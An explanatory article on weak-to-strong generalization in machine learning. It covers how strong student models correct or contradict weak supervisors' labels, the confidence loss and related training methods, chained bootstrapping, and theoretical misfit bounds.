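# When Strong Student Models Contradict Their Weak Supervisors in Weak-to-Strong Training

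## What it means for a student model to contradict its supervisor

Weak-to-strong training trains a capable AI model, the strong student, on answers from a less capable one, the weak supervisor. These answers are called weak labels, and some of them are wrong. A student contradicts its supervisor when it gives a different answer to the same example. Students often end up more accurate than their supervisors, which is possible only if they correct some of the supervisors' mistakes. They also contradict their supervisors on some examples the supervisors got right, and those contradictions are errors. An experimenter can easily tell corrections from errors with an answer key, but doing so is much harder without one.

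### The set-up and its score

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the method in December 2023. An experiment needs a task with known correct answers (the true labels) and two pretrained models, one larger than the other, that have already learned from a large body of general data. The experimenters finetune the smaller model, or train it further on this one task, with true labels. This model is the supervisor, and it labels a new set of examples. The experimenters then finetune the larger model on these weak labels alone. Finally, they finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels. This copy's performance is called the strong ceiling, and it is an estimate of what the larger model can do with correct labels.

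Most of the paper's tasks were language tasks with two possible answers. For instance, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judged whether that answer was correct. Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. The labels were probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that a candidate answer is correct. The student and supervisor agree on an item if they assign the higher probability to the same answer, and disagree otherwise.

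The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples, the ceiling model on 90% and the student on 80%. The student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that falls to 60% scores −0.5. The formula also works with other measures of performance. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the set-up on openly available models, measured how reliably a model ranks correct items above incorrect ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of AI agents had to raise PGR.

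### People as weak supervisors

The small model in these experiments stands in for a person. Developers steer current systems largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post announcing the paper, gives the example of a system that writes millions of lines of new, possibly dangerous code that even experts would struggle to understand. People judging such code would be weak supervisors, and some of their labels would be wrong.

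One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervisor, for example by having AI systems criticise each other's work in front of a human judge. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with the weak-to-strong approach, which leaves the labels as poor as they are and tries to make the student generalise well from them. This could work because a model that can write complicated code has probably already formed, during pretraining, some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. Training on the labels then only has to draw out that representation rather than teach the skill.

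Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, described the aim in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as drawing out the strong model's abilities as if it had been trained on true labels. Using the method on tasks that nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization", which Leike was not a fan of taking. In the experiments, researchers hold back the true labels and use them afterwards to compute PGR, but the tasks that the experiments stand in for have no true labels available.

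Burns and colleagues give two more reasons the analogy may make the method look better than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including people's mistakes, but current large models have had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of small ones. Pretraining text also already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, which may make the student's ability easier to bring out than a superhuman ability would be. The analogy also suits some questions better than others. A student can correct its supervisor about whether a program has a security hole, because the answer does not depend on the supervisor's opinion. It is much less clear what a correction would be when the student is supposed to learn the supervisor's own preference.

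### Counting corrections and mistakes

A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers cannot beat it. The two are right on the same test examples, so their accuracies are equal and PGR is 0. Yet naive finetuning, the basic form of the training, rewards copying. It lowers the student's loss (the quantity that training minimises) whenever the student's predictions move closer to the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this should end in perfect imitation. Success therefore depends on the student falling somewhat short of the imitation it is trained for, a point that EleutherAI also makes.

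A single example with two possible answers allows four cases: both models are right, both are wrong, only the student is right (a correction), or only the supervisor is right (a mistake by the student). Engineers face the same four cases when they replace one version of a model with another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the errors that the new version fixes "positive flips" and the errors that it introduces "negative flips". *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, calls them "wins" and "losses".

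Two quantities describe the disagreements. The disagreement rate, D, is the share of all examples on which the two models answer differently. The share of correct disagreements, q, is the fraction of those examples on which the student is right. With only two answers available, exactly one model is right whenever they differ. Corrections therefore make up qD of all examples and mistakes make up (1 − q)D. Write B for the share on which both are right. Then:

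student accuracy = B + qD

supervisor accuracy = B + (1 − q)D

Subtracting the second line from the first removes B and leaves the gain:

gain = qD − (1 − q)D = D(2q − 1)

The student comes out ahead if q is above one half and behind if q is below it. D only sets the scale. Take a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student that contradicts it on 20% of examples:

| Share of all examples | q = 0.75 | q = 0.25 |
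|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65% | 55% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 25% |
| Only the student right | 15% | 5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 5% | 15% |
| Supervisor accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Student accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |

An observer without the true labels can see only the last row of the table. One student has gained ten points of accuracy and the other has lost ten, yet both agree with the supervisor on 80% of examples. A student that disagrees with this supervisor on 20% of examples could have any accuracy from 50% to 90%.

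The one-half threshold is hard to meet because the supervisor is usually right. If the student contradicted this supervisor on random examples, q would be 0.3, the supervisor's error rate, and contradicting it on 20% of examples would lower accuracy from 70% to 62%. To improve on the supervisor, the student needs the share of its contradictions that fall on the supervisor's errors to be well above the supervisor's overall error rate. This is harder when the supervisor is more accurate. If its accuracy were 95%, random contradictions would be right only 5% of the time.

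The supervisor's accuracy puts some limits on how many disagreements can be corrections and how many agreements can be correct. A supervisor with 70% accuracy is wrong on 30% of examples, so the student can correct it on at most 30%. If the student contradicts it on more than 60%, the student must have made more mistakes than corrections. Both models can be right on at most 70% of examples, so if they agree on 80%, they share errors on at least 10%. When disagreement is modest, as it ordinarily is, neither bound determines whether it is mostly good or mostly bad.

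Two models' accuracies only loosely determine how often they disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy. If the second keeps every correct answer of the first and adds a few, they differ on 1% of cases; if their errors never overlap, they differ on 19%. The 19% is the sum of their error rates, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives as the upper limit on disagreement for any pair of models. High agreement is not evidence of copying either. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if neither helped train the other.

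With more than two possible answers, as in a chess puzzle where the answer is a move, both models can be wrong in different ways. Let r be the fraction of disagreements on which the supervisor is right. The student is still right on a fraction q, and on the remaining 1 − q − r neither is. The gain becomes:

gain = D(q − r)

With two possible answers, r equals 1 − q, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With more than two, a student can be more accurate than its supervisor even when it is wrong in most of their disagreements. If they disagree on 20% of examples (D), and on those the student is right 40% of the time (q = 0.4) and the supervisor 25% (r = 0.25), the student gains 3 percentage points. On the other 35% of disputed examples, both are wrong.

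In practice, student models correct some of their supervisors' mistakes and also contradict some of their right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, grouped test examples by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right, then measured the student's accuracy in each group. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right only 42.2% of the time. On two-answer tasks, this means it wrongly contradicted the supervisor in the other 57.8% of cases.

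The same ambiguity arises when the answers are numbers and the measure is squared error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two worlds that differ only in their true labels. The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both, so the distance between student and supervisor is too. The supervisor's answers contain one component that the student cannot represent and therefore leaves out. In the first world, that component is part of the truth, and leaving it out raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second, the truth contains the component with the opposite sign, and leaving it out lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. Any procedure that uses only unlabelled data will, in at least one of these worlds, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved on the supervisor.

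This is a constructed case, and extra assumptions can rule it out. If the student can represent the truth exactly, then in this kind of model any part of the supervisor's labels that it fails to reproduce must be error. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) uses roughly this reasoning to tie the size of the gain to the size of the disagreement. Without some such assumption, the amount of disagreement does not show whether the disagreements are mostly corrections or mostly mistakes. The remaining questions are what makes q high for one student and low for another, and whether anyone can estimate it without the true labels.

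### Leftover disagreement and rewarded disagreement

The meaning of a contradiction may depend partly on why the student disagrees. Under naive finetuning, nothing in the loss favours contradicting the supervisor, so any contradictions that remain result from imperfect fitting. The fit is imperfect because the data are finite, training stops after a few passes, and experimenters often add a mild penalty that discourages extreme solutions.

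A student can still disagree with its teacher after training, even when it has the capacity to match it. Stanton and colleagues found this in knowledge distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, usually a small model on a large one's. They trained an image classifier to imitate another with an identical design, and it fell well short of matching its teacher. They examined whether the training examples fail to determine how the teacher behaves on new inputs, and whether the optimisation fails to reach a close match even on the training examples. When they added synthetic images to the training set, the student agreed with its teacher more but became less accurate, because it had been more accurate than its teacher and was now copying it more closely.

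That remaining disagreement was helpful on balance, but it isn't guaranteed to be. When Stanton and colleagues used a group of three networks as a stronger teacher, higher agreement was associated with slightly higher accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement never reached 100%, but students that agreed more with their teachers tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak relation between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that the remaining disagreements are corrections when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

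More data or longer training can also remove leftover disagreement, and Burns and colleagues saw students with much weaker supervisors improve at first and then get worse before finishing one pass through the data. Some methods therefore change the loss so that contradicting a weak label can lower it. The best known is the auxiliary confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for being confident in its current prediction. This kind of disagreement can survive further training, since removing it no longer always lowers the loss. But the added term strengthens the student's current answer whether that answer corrects the supervisor or introduces a new mistake.

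## Training methods that let the student disagree

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Under naive finetuning, each example gives the student a single target, the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer. Burns and colleagues designed it for tasks with two possible answers, which can be called "yes" and "no". Write s for the student's probability that the answer is yes, w for the supervisor's probability (the weak label), and h for the student's prediction after rounding to 1 or 0. The loss on one example is:

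loss = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. For a target t it is:

CE(s, t) = −t · log(s) − (1 − t) · log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s equals t. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts. At α = 0 the second term disappears, which leaves naive finetuning.

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one:

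loss = CE(s, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

The student trains on a weighted average of the weak label and its own rounded answer. The training procedure recomputes h at every step, so the target changes as the student does.

Suppose the weak label is 0.8 and the student predicts 0.3, which rounds to 0. The supervisor's answer is yes and the student's is no.

| α | Target | Effect on a student at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
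| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.8 | Moves strongly towards yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Moves slightly towards yes, but the target is still a no |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | Moves further towards no |

The target favours the student's answer when (1 − α) · w is below one half, or equivalently when α is above 1 − 1/(2w). For a weak label of 0.8, α must be above 0.375. A less confident label of 0.6 requires an α of only about 0.17, and a fully certain label of 1 requires more than 0.5. Burns and colleagues used final α values of 0.5 and 0.75. At those values the target on a disputed example never favours the supervisor's answer, though a label of 1 produces a tie at α = 0.5. The weak label still affects how confident the student becomes in its answer. That answer can also still change, because training on other examples changes the same parameters, but the disputed example itself no longer pushes the student to switch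 to the supervisor's answer.

The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the target is the same whether the student is right or wrong to disagree with the weak label. The loss also makes the student more confident in answers that the two models share. If the student's prediction is 0.7 and the weak label is 0.8, the target at α = 0.5 is 0.9, even when both models are wrong. The loss therefore reinforces the student's existing predictions whether or not they are correct, and its effect on accuracy depends on how high q already is when the student's own answers start to dominate the target.

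### Warm-up and class balance

At the start of training, the student has barely seen the task, so its answers carry little information. A high α then would reinforce whatever arbitrary leaning the untrained student had. Burns and colleagues therefore start at α = 0 and raise it linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up, the student learns from the weak labels which question it is supposed to answer. In the example above, the target favors the supervisor's answer until α passes 0.375, which happens 15% of the way through training if the final value is 0.5 and 10% if it is 0.75. After that, the weak label has lost most of its power to overturn the student's answer on that example.

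Setting a larger final α amounts to assuming that the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues had true labels to help them choose α. They checked their methods against these labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Someone without true labels for any similar task would have to choose α some other way.

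The second term also has a trivial solution, in which the student answers yes to everything with complete confidence. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues replace the fixed threshold of one half with one chosen separately for each batch, the group of examples that the student processes in one training step, so that exactly half of the student's predictions fall above it. With 32 examples in a batch, 16 become yes and 16 become no. This method uses the fact that half of the right answers in these datasets are yes.

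Rounding in this way can reverse the student's own answer. If most predictions in a batch are below 0.3, the threshold is too, and a prediction of 0.3 is rounded up to a yes. The target at α = 0.5 is then 0.9 instead of 0.4. This partly corrects a student's general bias towards no, and the student keeps mainly its ranking of the examples.

The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped considerably in a few cases. Burns and colleagues also had poor results from related confidence losses when they left out the balancing or when one answer was much more common than the other. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion of each answer from the weak labels. Their released code does this by matching the share of yes answers in a batch to the average weak label. Its default schedule is more abrupt than the paper's, with α rising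 only to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then jumping to 0.5. EleutherAI processed one example at a time, so it had no batch to balance and instead used the median of the student's last 32 predictions as the threshold.

All of this requires a short, fixed list of answers with roughly known proportions, so it does not carry over easily to tasks where the student writes free text or picks a chess move.

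### Earlier work on missing and noisy labels

The confidence loss adapts methods developed for two older problems, training with too few labels and training with faulty ones. In 1995 David Yarowsky used what is now called self-training to work out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. A classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels more sentences itself, retrains on the larger set, and repeats this until the results stop changing. In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee applied a similar idea to neural networks, calling the model's own answers "pseudo-labels".

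In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which adds a penalty on entropy to the ordinary loss. Entropy measures a model's uncertainty. It is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability and zero when it gives one answer all the probability. The penalty needs no labels, so a model can also learn from unlabelled examples. The penalty makes sense if the classes form fairly separate groups, since a good classifier should then seldom be uncertain.

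The direct predecessor of the confidence loss is bootstrapping, a method for noisy labels that Reed, Lee and colleagues described in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014). They replaced each training label with a mixture of the label and the model's current prediction. Their "soft" version mixes in the model's probabilities, which they note amounts to entropy minimisation. Their "hard" version mixes in the model's top answer, as the confidence loss does. On a task of recognising emotions in photographs of faces, the hard version reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the soft version and 85.3% for ordinary training.

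Reed and colleagues were much more cautious about overruling labels. When they corrupted the labels of handwritten digits, the hard version of their method worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the label and 0.2 on the model's answer. This reduced the penalty for disagreeing, but because each label was a definite class rather than a set of probabilities, it kept the larger share of any disputed target. The confidence loss puts a weight of 0.5 or 0.75 on the student's answer, so the label no longer has the larger share. This may be reasonable when the student is a large pretrained model that already knows something about the task, which Reed's networks were not.

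Their argument for bootstrapping also depends on the kind of error. A wrong label tends to conflict with what the model predicts for similar inputs. Giving such labels less weight helps the model form a more coherent picture of each class, which makes other wrong labels easier to spot. This is plausible for scattered errors, but if a weak supervisor makes the same mistake on all similar inputs, its wrong labels are consistent and there is no conflict for the model to detect. Burns and colleagues make the related point that their supervisors' errors depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

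Self-training also has a weakness, often called confirmation bias, in which a model that learns from its own wrong answers becomes more certain of them. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels carries "the risk of ending up with a delusional agent".

EleutherAI tried self-training in rounds, where a trained student relabels its own training set and a fresh copy of the same model trains on the new labels. EleutherAI hoped this would limit the damage from imitation, since even a copy that reproduced its labels perfectly would be as good as the first student. Two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern is most natural to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

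### Other ways to weaken the pull of the label

Rounding is what lets the second term of the confidence loss make the student more confident. It turns a prediction of 0.3 into a target of 0, and the term pushes the prediction toward that target. If the target were the student's unrounded prediction, held fixed while the student takes a step, the student would already match it and the term would contribute no gradient. Including the term would then only reduce the weight on the weak label.

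**Plain entropy loss.** The alternative to rounding is to let the target change together with the prediction. The second term then becomes an entropy penalty:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · H(s), where H(s) = CE(s, s)

The difference is largest for undecided students. The entropy penalty has almost no effect on a student at 0.49, while the rounded version pushes it towards 0 about as hard as it ever pushes. So the confidence loss commits the student to answers that it only barely favours. Burns and colleagues tried the entropy penalty and a similar term that rewards squared distance from one half. Both looked useful when they trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, but were generally worse than the main loss when they finetuned the whole model. (Their appendix prints the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would reward indecision.)

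**Product loss.** Here the target multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1:

target = s · w / (s · w + (1 − s) · (1 − w))

If the student's probability of yes is s = 0.3 and the supervisor's is w = 0.8, the products are 0.24 for yes and 0.14 for no. Dividing 0.24 by their sum gives a target of 0.63. The target always falls on the same side of one half as the more confident model's probability. If the student's probability were 0.05 instead, the target would be 0.17, which is still a no. The method holds each target fixed during the training step and needs no batch threshold, so Burns and colleagues thought it might suit tasks where the student generates text. In early tests it beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss.

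**Reverse KL.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the result depends on the order in which one takes them. Minimising ordinary cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the forward version:

forward KL = w · log(w / s) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w) / (1 − s))

The reverse version swaps the two models:

reverse KL = s · log(s / w) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s) / (1 − w))

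Forward KL weights its two terms by the supervisor's probabilities, so the loss is very large when the student gives almost no probability to the supervisor's preferred answer. Reverse KL weights them by the student's own probabilities, so an answer the student has nearly ruled out adds little to the loss. Both losses are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's, so reverse KL does not reward disagreement. It only penalizes firm disagreement less. Reverse KL also needs probabilities rather than hard labels, because the loss is infinite if the supervisor gives an answer zero probability and the student does not.

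In most settings tested in experiments from 2025, reverse KL and the closely related reverse cross-entropy produced better students than forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy, and were more robust to noisy labels.

**Adaptive weighting.** A fixed α applies the same balance to every example. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, gave each image its own weight, so that a confident student would rely more on itself. They call the weight β, and their formula for it simplifies to:

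β = P(supervisor's answer) / (P(supervisor's answer) + P(student's answer))

Both probabilities come from the student. The weight on the student's own answer, β, is 0.5 when the models agree. When they disagree, β falls as the student becomes more confident, which is the opposite of the stated aim. For example, a student that gives the weak model's label a probability of 0.3 puts a weight of 0.3 on its own answer, and if that probability drops to 0.05, so does the weight. Reversing the signs of the exponents in the original formula would produce the intended behaviour, with weights of 0.7 and 0.95.

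Guo and colleagues report slightly better results with the adaptive loss than with a fixed weight. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the adaptive loss beat the fixed one by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points when students learned from the weak model's predictions alone. If the experiments used the formula as printed, that gain came from giving the supervisor's predictions the most weight where the student disagreed most strongly.

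The table compares the losses on one disputed example with a weak label of 0.8. Each number shows how strongly the loss pushes the student's log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), in a single training step. A positive number means a push towards the supervisor's answer, and a negative number means a push away from it. The calculation rounds at one half and holds the adaptive weight fixed during the step.

| Loss | Student at 0.3 | Student at 0.05 |
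|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Plain entropy loss, α = 0.5 | +0.16 | +0.31 |
| Product loss | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Reverse KL | +0.47 | +0.21 |
| Adaptive weight, as printed | +0.26 | +0.71 |

Naive finetuning pulls the student towards its supervisor most strongly when the student disagrees most firmly. The product loss and reverse KL pull least in that case, so a firm disagreement can survive for a long time. But they still pull towards the supervisor, so enough training on this example alone would make the student agree. The confidence loss at α = 0.75 has a stable point at 0.2, on the student's side. It moves a student at 0.3 down towards 0.2 and a student at 0.05 up towards it, which preserves the disagreement but keeps it moderate.

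A simpler option is to leave out examples on which the student is already confident. EleutherAI tested this with a "confidence-window" loss, setting the cut-off at the weak labels' median confidence. This loss therefore doesn't train the student on labels it confidently disagrees with, or on those it confidently agrees with. EleutherAI found neither this loss nor the entropy loss convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

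Another approach is to make the student generally worse at fitting its labels. Burns and colleagues tried stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and restricting finetuning to a small set of changes to the model. None of them helped noticeably. These measures make it harder for the student to learn the supervisor's correct labels as well as its errors, and they don't favour the student's own answer over any other.

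### Chained bootstrapping

"Bootstrapping" has two meanings in this field. In self-bootstrapping, which includes the confidence loss, a single model's predictions become part of its own targets while it trains. In chained bootstrapping, several models train one after another, and each finished model provides all the labels for the next, larger one. Chained bootstrapping comes from a long-standing proposal in AI alignment, in which people would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one, and so on.

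Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. Their chain had four models:

1. Finetune the smallest model on 50,000 puzzles with true answers.
2. Have it label 50,000 new puzzles with the move it considers most likely.
3. Finetune a somewhat larger model on those labels.
4. Have that model label another 50,000 new puzzles, and finetune a third, larger model on them.
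5. Repeat the step once more to train the largest model.

When training passes through a chain of progressively larger models, the final student can contradict the original supervisor without a special loss, because it sees only the labels of the model just below it. Chess was a natural place to try this, since naive finetuning recovered much of the performance gap when student and supervisor were close in size and little when they were far apart. Chaining worked better than training the final student directly on the original supervisor's labels in chess, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

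Using new puzzles at each step matters because a model that relabels its own training examples may partly repeat the labels it has just learned, including the wrong ones. On new examples, it has to rely on what it has generalised. New examples aren't always available, though. The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) use a shorter chain with one intermediate model, such as a 3-billion-parameter language model between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The intermediate model relabels the same dataset it trained on.

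Whether errors shrink or build up depends on what happens at each link. Take a task with two possible answers and a supervisor with error rate e. Suppose the next model corrects a fraction c of the supervisor's errors and gets wrong a fraction m of what the supervisor had right. Its error rate is then:

new error rate = (1 − c) · e + m · (1 − e)

If c and m stay the same along the chain, a supervisor with 70% accuracy can lead to very different results:

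| Accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 40%, m = 5% | 70% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| c = 30%, m = 20% | 70% | 65% | 62.5% | 61.3% |

In the second chain, each model corrects nearly a third of its supervisor's errors, yet accuracy falls at every link. In the first chain, accuracy rises by less at each link and would level off at 88.9% however many models were added. As its labels improve, the share of disagreements in which the student is right falls from 77% at the first link to 62% at the third. To keep accuracy rising at the same rate, each new model has to change fewer right answers to wrong ones than the model before it, or correct a larger fraction of the remaining errors.

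Correcting a larger fraction of the errors may get harder, because those that survive a link in the chain tend to be ones that were easy for the student to imitate or that it would have made anyway. If the next model is similar, it may pick them up just as easily. But a larger model may have knowledge that the smaller ones lacked, and short steps give it better labels than the original supervisor could have provided.

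A chain also loses information. The confidence loss keeps the original weak label in every target, so that label still has some influence on training. In a chain, once the second model has replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the third model's training data contains only the wrong answer, with no sign that it was disputed. Checking each link for such errors would require true labels for at least a sample.

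One way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to filter the labels before the student trains on them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) applies this to a chain of models in which each student supervises the next. A small network estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is right, and the next student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. With this filter, the gains compounded from one student to the next, and the chain did better than training directly from the weakest model. The filter must be trained on examples with true labels, although these can come from a different dataset.

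## What mathematical theory says about when disagreement helps

Several mathematical results give conditions under which a student's disagreements with its supervisor must be mostly corrections. Nearly all of them analyse plain imitation, where the student disagrees only because it fits the supervisor imperfectly. This disagreement helps if whatever prevents a closer fit, such as the limited range of functions the student can represent or a shortage of data, blocks more of the supervisor's errors than of its right answers.

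### The misfit theorem

The best-known result, from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applies when the answers are numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. It relates the student's improvement to its misfit, the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

So the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The theorem places no conditions on the supervisor, but it makes three assumptions about the student:

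- The functions that the student can represent form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer and leaves the rest frozen.
- The truth is one of these functions. In the usual terminology, the target is "realisable", or within the student's reach.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels across all possible inputs, not only on a finite sample.

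The proof is short. Write s for the student's answer to an input, w for the supervisor's and t for the true one. Since w − t equals (w − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging over inputs gives:

avg (w − t)² = avg (w − s)² + avg (s − t)² + 2 · avg [(w − s)(s − t)]

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The theorem therefore follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, moving the student's function slightly towards the truth would also bring it closer to the weak labels. The moved function would still be in the set, because the set is convex and contains both the student's function and the truth. But no function in the set is closer to the weak labels than the student's, so the last term cannot be negative.

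With only two inputs, we can plot a model as a point in a plane whose coordinates are its answers to the first and second inputs. Suppose the truth is (1, 0), the supervisor answers (0, 1), and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. If we sum squared differences instead of averaging them, the supervisor's error is 1 + 1 = 2. The student learns (0, 0), the closest point on the axis to (0, 1). Its error is 1, so it improves on the supervisor by 1, which equals its misfit, the squared distance between their answers. The supervisor was off by 1 on each input, and the student copied the first error but not the second, because it can represent only points whose second coordinate is 0.

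In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The match was also fairly close when small language models scored essays by learners of English.

### When the truth is out of reach

The theorem no longer applies if the student cannot represent the truth. Suppose the student is still restricted to the horizontal axis, but the truth is (0, 1) and the supervisor's answer is (0, 0.8). The supervisor's error is 0.2² = 0.04. The student again learns (0, 0), so its error is 1. The misfit is 0.8² = 0.64, and all of it comes from the student discarding an almost correct answer. Applying the theorem anyway would give a student error of at most 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.60, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative.

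*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proves a version for this case, which adds error terms to the right-hand side. One is of order √ε, where ε is the smallest error that any function within the student's reach can achieve. The others shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Because of the square root, a small ε can add a much larger term, so an ε of 0.01 adds one of order 0.1. In the example, ε is 1, and the explicit constants in the proof give an upper limit of 1.8 on the student's error. This limit is correct but far too loose to show an improvement on 0.04.

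Li and Cai, whose two indistinguishable worlds appeared earlier, give an exact formula for students that learn a linear function of fixed features. Such a student splits every function into a part it can represent and a part it drops. The result is:

gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student drops − the part of the truth that it cannot represent

Both parts are average squared sizes. The misfit combines the same two components, but it doesn't keep them apart:

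| | Truth (1, 0), supervisor (0, 1) | Truth (0, 1), supervisor (0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error dropped | 1 | 0.04 |
| Truth out of reach | 0 | 1 |
| Gain | 1 | −0.96 |
| Misfit | 1 | 0.64 |

The formula also shows why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. A supervisor's error harms the student only if the student can represent it, so a large error can do less harm than a small one. In one pair of cases that Li and Cai construct, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

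A larger student may still be unable to represent the truth. In the simulations accompanying the misfit theorem, when the two models were swapped so that the one with better features supplied the labels, the misfit equalled the accuracy lost instead of the accuracy gained. The same thing happened without a swap when both models had very little pretraining data. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, which made it the weaker model for the theorem's purposes.

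Someone using the method can measure the misfit without true labels, but needs them to check whether the student can match the truth. That check involves training the student on true labels and seeing whether any error remains. Using the theorem to choose among students also requires true labels, to measure each supervisor's error. The researchers trained one student for each of several supervisors and picked the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. This picked the best student on two of three datasets of molecular properties, but on the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. On two of the datasets, some of the calculated limits on student error were negative, so the theorem's conditions cannot have held exactly.

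With some true labels, there is a more direct way to find out whether the student improved. Expanding the squares gives an identity that holds for any student and supervisor:

gain = avg (w² − s²) − 2 · avg [t · (w − s)]

Only the last average depends on the true labels. Li and Cai show that a random sample of true labels can estimate it, and that the number needed to tell whether the gain is positive or negative grows with the inverse square of the gain's size. A gain half as large therefore requires about four times as many labels.

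### From squared error to class probabilities

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification and cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function ψ and measures how far ψ at one point x lies above its tangent line at another point y:

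divergence(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y) · (x − y)

If ψ(x) is x², this is the squared difference (x − y)². If ψ is the negative of entropy, it is the KL divergence. The projection argument works for the whole family, although the order of the two arguments now matters. For classification, the student must minimise the reverse KL divergence, which puts its own probabilities first. With a convex set of functions and the truth within reach, this gives:

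student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − reverse KL misfit

Both cross-entropies are relative to the true labels.

Convexity fails here because averaging the probabilities of two logistic classifiers does not usually give another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the frozen student. This adds an error term of order 1/√k for two classes, so halving the term takes four times as many classifiers. For c classes, the term is of order √(c/k). The proof also requires keeping the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

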